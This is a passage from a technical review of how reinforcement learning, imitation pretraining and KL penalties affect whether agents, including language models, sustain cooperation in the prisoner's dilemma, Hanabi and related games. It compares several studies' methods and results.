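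In the 26 runs without pretraining, players generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. The pretrained networks started out cooperating almost fully but quickly unlearned part of this behavior, and 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, which is 56% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

The same network and reward training thus led to different outcomes from different starting points. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that conditional cooperation is a best reply to itself, but defecting is the best reply to an opponent that does not respond to similarity. When both players start from random weights, neither gives the other a reason to cooperate. Pretraining makes both players conditional cooperators at once, as copying tit-for-tat into both would.

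Conditional cooperation probably survived better here than in Barnett and Burden's DQN pairs partly because the agents had to keep practising it. In every game they see a noisy reading of their difference, so they keep learning from how they respond to larger and smaller values. Tit-for-tat players who both cooperate get no practice at responding to defection. Even so, the final agents often cooperated only a little when the difference was small. The pretraining was also a form of reward training, so the experiment does not show how well a strategy learned by imitation would last.

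### Penalties that hold a learner near its copy

An experimenter can slow such drift by adding a penalty to the reward training for moving away from the copy. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(s; θ) from the section on copying, with the frozen copy now in the teacher's place. The learner then minimises

reward loss + λ × average of KL(s; θ) over a set of situations,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Wołczyk and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the situations. In kickstarting, they are the ones that the learner currently meets. In behavioural-cloning replay, they come from a stored collection that the experimenter gathered before the reward training.

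Their most relevant experiment used NetHack, a game of exploring randomly generated dungeons. The starting network had learned by imitation from 115 billion recorded steps of AutoAscend, a hand-written program, and scored over 5,000 points. Reward training without a penalty lowered the network's performance, which did not recover. With kickstarting, the network reached more than 10,000 points, and with replay it also scored higher than the starting network. The imitation network rarely got past the first level of the dungeon, while AutoAscend went much deeper, so early in reward training the network had little chance to practice its skills on later levels.

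Replay worked better than kickstarting when the network started with a skill that it needed only later. In a sequence of four robot tasks, a network that already knew the last two completed the whole sequence 80% of the time with replay. Kickstarting failed because it also held the network to its useless behaviour in the first two tasks.

For tit-for-tat, replay seems the better choice. Suppose a learner's rate of retaliation falls from 99% to 50%, which gives a divergence of about 0.64 after each defection. If the learner meets a defection in 1% of its rounds, kickstarting adds only about 0.006 to the average penalty. Replay adds 0.32 if half the situations in its stored collection follow a defection. Kickstarting would therefore barely protect retaliation in peaceful play, unless the experimenter forces some players to defect.

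In Hanabi, a penalty has preserved conventions that reward training alone would have replaced. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, wanted artificial partners that play like people. They first trained recurrent networks to imitate 101,096 human games for two players and 46,525 for three. Starting from the copies' weights, they then continued with PPO and minimised

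(1 − λ) × PPO loss + λ × KL(copy, learner),

with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. The average score of the two-player agents rose by 3 to 4 points to almost 23. One of the copies had scored 0 in 17.7% of its games by losing all its lives, and further training reduced this to 0.04%.

They trained several two-player agents from the same copy, changing only λ, to measure the penalty's effect. The copy chose the same action as the human player in 67.4% of situations from games it had not trained on.

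| λ | Same action as the human player | Perfect scores in 5,000 games | Scores of 0 in 5,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

All these agents scored higher with themselves than the copy did. But when Dizdarević and colleagues paired them with the copy, the agents with no penalty (λ = 0) or a weak one (λ = 0.01) did much worse than with themselves, because they had adopted conventions the copy did not share. With a strong penalty, the agents stayed close to human play but also kept more of the copy's mistakes, and the agent at λ = 0.70 lost 113 games.

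In a three-player test, the copy averaged 7.19 points when playing with itself, but after further training without a penalty, the agent averaged only 3.99. Its score dropped early in that training and then recovered slowly. Dizdarević and colleagues did not see this drop with other training settings, so removing the penalty does not always cause it.

All players in Hanabi share the same score, so selfish incentives cannot have caused the drift. Conventions that work equally well earn the same reward, just as tit-for-tat and constant cooperation do while both players cooperate. In a social dilemma the drift could do more damage, because a partner can exploit it.

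A strategy that survives only with a penalty is not stable under the original reward training. The penalty is a form of imitation and would pull even an untrained network towards the copy. To explain why reward training failed, the experimenter should also run it from the copy with λ = 0, or lower λ to zero during the run and then train long enough to see whether the strategy lasts.

### Language models trained by reward

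Language models already have behavior learned from supervised training before they face a social dilemma. They are trained first on large amounts of text and then on examples of following instructions. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this learned behavior prevents mutual defection. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on the usual prisoner's dilemma, with 10 rounds and a discount factor of 0.9. The prompts called the moves A and B and did not name the game, so the models could not easily rely on descriptions of it in their training text.

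Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces moves from games that scored higher than comparable games. Each model played against itself. Every model initially earned more points per round than two defectors would, then drifted to mutual defection. The same happened in two games about dividing items, one of which let the players talk freely. In both, some Qwen models improved before collapsing. In the game with conversation, the models told each other honestly how much they valued the items, then demanded everything for themselves.

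In the prisoner's dilemma, training included no penalty for moving away from the original model. In the other two games, the penalty had a weight of 0.001, which did not prevent the collapse. This weight cannot be compared directly with the weights used in Hanabi because the two studies scaled their rewards differently.

Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment. Let A_t be the learner's advantage in round t, meaning how much more its game earned from that round on than the average of comparable games, and let B_t be the same for its partner. Plain GRPO reinforces the learner's move in round t in proportion to A_t. Advantage Alignment uses

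A_t + βγB_t Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A_k

instead. The sum is positive if the learner has recently done well, and the extra term then reinforces moves that help the partner. If the learner has recently done badly, it reinforces moves that hurt the partner. The rule therefore builds a tendency to reciprocate into the training.

With this term, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 2.96 points per round in games with itself, compared with 1.0 when β was set to 0 and everything else was unchanged. The agents trained with the term also cooperated with a constant cooperator. Against a constant defector, they lost the first round and defected from then on. They apparently did not learn to defect in the final round of games with themselves, since two players that cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth would average 2.8.

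The two versions trained the same kind of small add-on weights in the same model, so a lack of capacity does not explain why plain GRPO ended in defection. But Advantage Alignment was not fully reliable. One of eight runs was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma, and two of eight runs in each of the other games ended at the payoff of constant defection. Unlike ordinary reward learning, it also needs the partner's rewards during training.

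The decay under plain GRPO may not carry over to a model trained to copy tit-for-tat. These models had some inclination to cooperate, but nobody had trained them to retaliate, and in some cases their first games earned well below the 3 points of steady cooperation. Fine-tuning Qwen on tit-for-tat's moves before running the same GRPO training would come much closer to a complete test. With the discount factor of 0.9, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself, at least if the model does not keep track of the final round.

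More general training by reward may also affect cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three published versions of each of seven language models: the base model trained on text, the version after supervised training on demonstrations, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds. The prompts gave a 99% chance of another round and showed either the last two rounds or the last forty.

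Across the six games with two actions, showing the longer history reduced cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in the supervised versions and 11 in the final versions. Most of the difference between the base and final versions came with supervised training, before the preference or reward training. With the longer history, both later versions also cooperated less on average than the base models in each of these games. In one game, each of three players can pay a cost to benefit the other two. At the highest ratio of benefit to cost, base models paid in 54.3% of cases, supervised versions in 15.9% and final versions in 11.7%.

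The base models' rate in this game stayed between 52.9% and 54.3% across all four ratios tested, so they may have chosen almost at random and had no cooperative strategy for training to destroy. The supervised training covered general instructions, not the moves of a cooperative player, and the later rewards did not come from these games. Liu and colleagues therefore provide evidence about how ordinary training changes a model's cooperation, but not about whether reward training preserves a strategy that the model has learned to copy.

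## The same networks trained by reward under different conditions

Reward training can sometimes show what copying is meant to show, that a network has the capacity to represent cooperation. If a network learns to cooperate in one run, and the same network learns to defect when the experimenter changes only the opponents, the algorithm or the starting values, a lack of capacity cannot explain the defection. The cooperative run also shows that reward training can produce cooperation under at least one set of conditions, which copying cannot show. Several experiments come close to this design.

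### Learners and random opponents in one pool

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) trained recurrent networks with 128 hidden units on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each player 1 point per round and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself when the discount factor is at least 1/2, leaving aside the last round.

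Each learner plays half its games with another learner and half with a randomly generated strategy. A random strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, each drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The learner isn't told which kind of opponent it has, so it has to infer this from the moves.

The researchers used two algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method that makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than the network had estimated. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains the network to predict how a game will continue, including both players' moves and rewards. During play, a PPI agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the future reward Q(x, a) of each move a after the history x. It then chooses moves with probability

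π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) exp(βQ(x, a)),

where p is the network's own prediction of what the agent would do and β sets how strongly the simulations count. After 20,000 games, the researchers reset the weights to random values and train the network on all the games so far. They repeat this for 30 phases.

Under both algorithms, the learners ended up cooperating with each other, on average over ten random seeds. When the researchers removed the random strategies, so that each learner played only with other learners, both algorithms led to mutual defection. Both also led to mutual defection when the random strategies stayed in the pool but the network received a description of its opponent at the start of each game. This description listed the opponent's probabilities if it was a random strategy and was all zeros if it was a learner.

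The second result rules out a lack of capacity particularly clearly, because the defecting network had more information than the cooperating one and could have ignored it. It probably defected because the description lets a network learn separate rules for the two kinds of opponent, so what it learns about adapting to random strategies need not affect how it treats other learners.

PPI combines reward with imitation. It begins with supervised pretraining on 200,000 games between random strategies, and every later phase uses behavioural cloning to imitate the agents' own improved play. The pretraining does not copy a cooperative strategy, because the random strategies cooperate only about half the time on average, and we would expect only about four of the 400,000 players to have all five probabilities within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's. When the researchers removed the random opponents, they also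 replaced the PPI pretraining games with purely random moves, so that comparison changes two things at once. A2C has no pretraining stage, and its agents choose moves directly from the network without simulating ahead. Its results are therefore clearer proof that the network can represent cooperation, although the researchers tuned A2C's settings for each experiment.

### The proposed route through extortion

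Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to a process that begins with extortion. An extortionate player makes cooperation its partner's most profitable choice, but keeps most of the gains. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a player cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. If its partner always defects, both soon earn 1 point per round. If the partner always cooperates, the partner averages about 1.91 points and the extortioner about 3.73. A partner that adapts to maximise its own reward will therefore cooperate, even though this raises the extortioner's reward by three times as much as its own.

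Two such players do badly together, because after their first mutual defection neither cooperates again. But each can earn more by cooperating more, since its partner rewards cooperation. Reward training can therefore move both from extortion towards mutual cooperation.

The researchers tested the steps separately. They first trained a PPI agent only against random strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to a good reply. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and they became cooperative.

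With A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25 points per round against the frozen one, which could therefore average at most 0.5. But when two A2C extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first and then fell back to defection in some runs. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. The random opponents in the mixed pool may also help prevent this collapse, because they keep giving the learners practice responding to defection.

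These tests show that each step can happen, but they do not show that the mixed pool goes through the steps in the same order. Games from early in mixed training fit the account, since learners tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperated more later in the game. The learners also often defected against random strategies that did not reciprocate, so they had not learned to cooperate with everyone.

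### A change in the learning rule

The idea that mutual extortion leads to cooperation comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024). Its "learning-aware" agents play many games in a row with the same partner and remember the earlier ones, so they can see how the partner changes as it learns. "Naive" agents remember only the current game and update their weights after each batch of games.

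Suppose a naive partner plays B games in parallel and then learns from all of them together. A single move in one game changes the partner's update only slightly, but the update affects all B games that follow. The researchers' algorithm, COALA-PG, therefore credits each move with

(R_now + R_later) / B,

where R_now is the agent's reward in the rest of that one game and R_later is its total reward in all later games across the whole batch. An older rule, M-FOS, gives too much weight to the reward from the current game, which drowns out the effect of each move on what the partner learns.

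In groups that mixed learning-aware and naive agents, learning-aware agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other. Agents with the same recurrent network defected when trained with the M-FOS rule. COALA-PG agents also failed to cooperate when the researchers removed the naive agents. The comparison between COALA-PG and M-FOS changes only the learning rule, so it is strong evidence that the rule caused the defection. The figures come from only five seeds, but one successful run is enough to show that the network can represent cooperation.

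Meulemans and colleagues also tested a two-player version of Clean Up, in which players can freeze each other with a beam. COALA-PG agents used the beam less, shared the cleaning more evenly and earned more than agents trained with the other rules. All the agents used the same type of recurrent network, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the other rules' poorer results. This extends the argument to a spatial game, although cooperation there is a matter of degree.

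### A change in the starting values

The proof by Bertrand and colleagues that two Q-learners can arrive at Pavlov makes the role of the starting point explicit. The two players share one table of reward estimates and remember one round. Pavlov has to be a best reply to itself for the result to hold. A player that defects once against Pavlov gains r_DC − r_CC immediately, where r_DC is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator and r_CC the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the next round both players defect, and it loses r_CC − r_DD. Cooperation therefore requires

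γ > (r_DC − r_CC) / (r_CC − r_DD).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The proof therefore does not cover the game that Sandholm and Crites's learners played. Weis and colleagues' payoffs give the same threshold.

If we lower the reward for defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 4, the threshold falls to 1/2, and a discount factor of 0.6 satisfies it. The players start by defecting in every situation and never explore. They then reach Pavlov in three stages:

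1. As both players keep defecting, the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2.5, the value of permanent mutual defection. If the estimate for cooperating in that situation started between 2.5 and 4.375, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and both players cooperate.
2. The players still defect after mutual cooperation, so they now alternate between the two outcomes. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 4.375. If the estimate for cooperating there started between 4.375 and 7.5, it too becomes the higher one.
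3. Both players now cooperate in every round, and their estimate for doing so rises towards 7.5.

The starting estimates for cooperating have to be high enough for the players to try it, but not so high that they disrupt the sequence. In experiments by Bertrand and colleagues, breaking any one of the conditions on the starting values prevented Pavlov from emerging, even though the table, payoffs and algorithm stayed the same.

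The players in this example always make the same move because they share a table, so they never encounter a round in which only one of them defected. Pavlov defects after such a round, but here that response comes from the starting values, not from learning. With exploration added, the researchers still proved that cooperation emerges with high probability if the exploration and learning rates are small enough. In their experiments, the players did not cooperate in any run with an exploration rate of 20%.

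In another experiment, a two-layer neural network first played a random opponent, which taught it to always defect. It then played itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%. After about 6,000 iterations it had learned Pavlov, so the same network had represented both strategies in a single run.

This kind of training cannot settle permanently on tit-for-tat. Among strategies that remember one round, only constant defection, Pavlov and grim trigger (which here cooperates only after mutual cooperation) are consistent with their own reward estimates when two copies play each other. To test whether the table or network can represent tit-for-tat, an experimenter has to set the weights by hand, copy the strategy, or train in another way.

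### Looser comparisons

Some experiments produce cooperation by changing the game or the reward, or have no matching run in which the network failed to cooperate. They can still prove that a network can represent cooperation, but they give weaker evidence about why another network defected.

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trained a two-layer network on a six-round prisoner's dilemma. Its opponent, called the "detective", searches the possible continuations of the game and chooses the moves that bring it the most reward. The network is rewarded for its own score against the detective. The detective exploits a network that always cooperates, so the network has to learn to make cooperation worthwhile for the detective.

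The network learned tit-for-tat, but only with an extra round of training against itself. The researchers prove that this extra training is equivalent to sharing rewards between the players. Without it, the network learned to defect first and then copy the opponent's last move, so two such players would defect forever. The researchers cite earlier studies to show that ordinary learners defect in this game, so the failed and successful runs may not have used exactly the same network.

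Their results in Coins are more informative about what a network can represent. On a 3 × 3 board, their recurrent agents averaged 0.33 points when playing with themselves, close to the 0.34 that two constant cooperators average. Against a constant defector they averaged −0.11, while a constant cooperator would average −0.31, so they apparently retaliated. An opponent that searched for the most profitable way to play against these agents cooperated fully. A single recurrent network can therefore cooperate and retaliate in some form in this small version of Coins without amTFT's written rule for switching, which makes it more plausible that a similar network could copy amTFT.

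*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) changed how players meet by letting agents in a population choose their partners. Each agent used one Q-learning network to make this choice and another to play the prisoner's dilemma. The playing network had one hidden layer and received only the partner's last move, usually made against another agent. This left four possible deterministic strategies: constant cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat and its opposite.

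The agents learned to defect when they were paired at random. When they could choose their partners, they first learned to pick cooperative ones and exploit them. More agents then began to retaliate against known defectors, and after about 15,000 episodes most games ended in mutual cooperation and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy. These results are averages over 14 runs.

The ability to choose partners gives cooperators more games and leaves defectors with fewer good partners. It may also remove a learning problem. An agent's input does not include its own last move, and with random partners that move has almost no effect on its next input. The Q-learning update therefore can't link a defection to the next partner's retaliation, so it favours defecting for the immediate reward. The network was able to play tit-for-tat throughout, but random matching gave it no usable signal for learning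 to do so.

The networks in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* learned by evolution. The researchers started with 40 sets of weights, tested each against a large collection of fixed strategies, kept the ten best and created variants of them for the next generation. They repeated this for 500 generations by default. A network with five hidden units averaged 2.91 points per round in a tournament of 176 strategies, and the winner averaged 2.96. In a tournament that flipped 5% of moves, a version trained with this kind of noise came second.

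Players were selected only on their own scores, yet the trained strategies were generally cooperative and did not defect first. Many opponents in the collection retaliate, so defecting early lowers a player's score. The study shows that the network can represent cooperation, but it does not explain why a network might fail to learn it, because it has no run in which the same network learned to defect.

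The table shows what changed between the cooperating and defecting runs.

| Study | Cooperation learned | Defection learned |
|---|---|---|
| Weis and colleagues | With learners and random strategies as unidentified opponents | With learners only, or with opponents identified |
| Meulemans and colleagues | With COALA-PG in a mixed group | With M-FOS in a mixed group, or with COALA-PG and no naive agents |
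| Bertrand and colleagues | With suitable starting values | With unsuitable starting values |
| Aghajohari and colleagues | With a best-responding opponent and self-play | With ordinary learners, in earlier studies |
| Anastassacos and colleagues | With a choice of partners | With random partners |
| *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies* | By evolution against fixed strategies | No matching run |

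### Comparing these results with copying

A network that learns to cooperate through reward training proves that it can represent cooperation, just as a copy does, because in both cases the experimenter has weights that play a cooperative strategy. The reward-trained network needs the same tests against defectors. In a copying experiment the experimenter chooses the strategy, whereas reward training may produce Pavlov or a strategy without a name. Either method can therefore show that a network can sustain cooperation, but copying tests more directly whether it can play a specific strategy, such as tit-for-tat or a particular harvesting rule.

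Copying usually takes much less computation than training by reward when somebody can write down the teacher's rule. A single logistic unit learns tit-for-tat from labelled examples in about a hundred training steps. Larger networks take longer, but the teacher can supply examples with almost no computation. By comparison, Weis and colleagues used 800,000 games, including pretraining, for a PPI network. Their A2C agents were still at an early stage after 70,000 iterations, or about 290 million games if each iteration used one batch of 4,096. Aghajohari and colleagues report that training on their six-round prisoner's dilemma takes about an hour on a data-centre graphics processor and that training on Coins takes 48 hours.

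The work required also depends on how many training methods the experimenter has to try. Barnett and Burden found that even ordinary reward training can be sensitive to its settings, and nobody can know beforehand how many changes of opponent or algorithm will be enough. Copying has less of an advantage in a harvesting game, however, because the experimenter may first have to train the parts of a teacher and check that the teacher cooperates.

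Copying also isolates the network's capacity better than reward training does, because the network doesn't have to search for rewarding behaviour, adapt to a changing partner or estimate future rewards. A failed copy still proves little by itself, as the earlier table of inferences showed, but it has fewer possible explanations than a failed reward-training run.

Experimenters can learn more about the original failure from reward training than from copying, provided they change one condition at a time. A successful copy shows only that the failure wasn't due to the network being unable to represent the strategy. Comparing COALA-PG with M-FOS identifies the learning rule as the cause, and comparing A2C runs with and without random opponents identifies the training pool. But a change that produces cooperation doesn't always show what was wrong before. Partner selection changes the incentives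 as well as the learning signal, and self-play with shared rewards changes the network's training objective.

The two approaches can be combined. A reward-trained network that cooperates can serve as the teacher for a network with a different architecture that failed to cooperate. For example, the recurrent agents that Aghajohari and colleagues trained in Coins could teach the selfish network from another study, once the experimenter had matched the two versions of the game. The experimenter would not have to write a rule by hand, but the copy might inherit unnoticed weaknesses from the teacher.

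Copying is most useful when every reward-based method has failed, because the experimenter can't learn from more failed runs whether to enlarge the network or keep changing the training. A successful copy would show that the existing network is large enough to play the strategy. It would also provide a cooperative partner for new learners and a starting point for further reward training.
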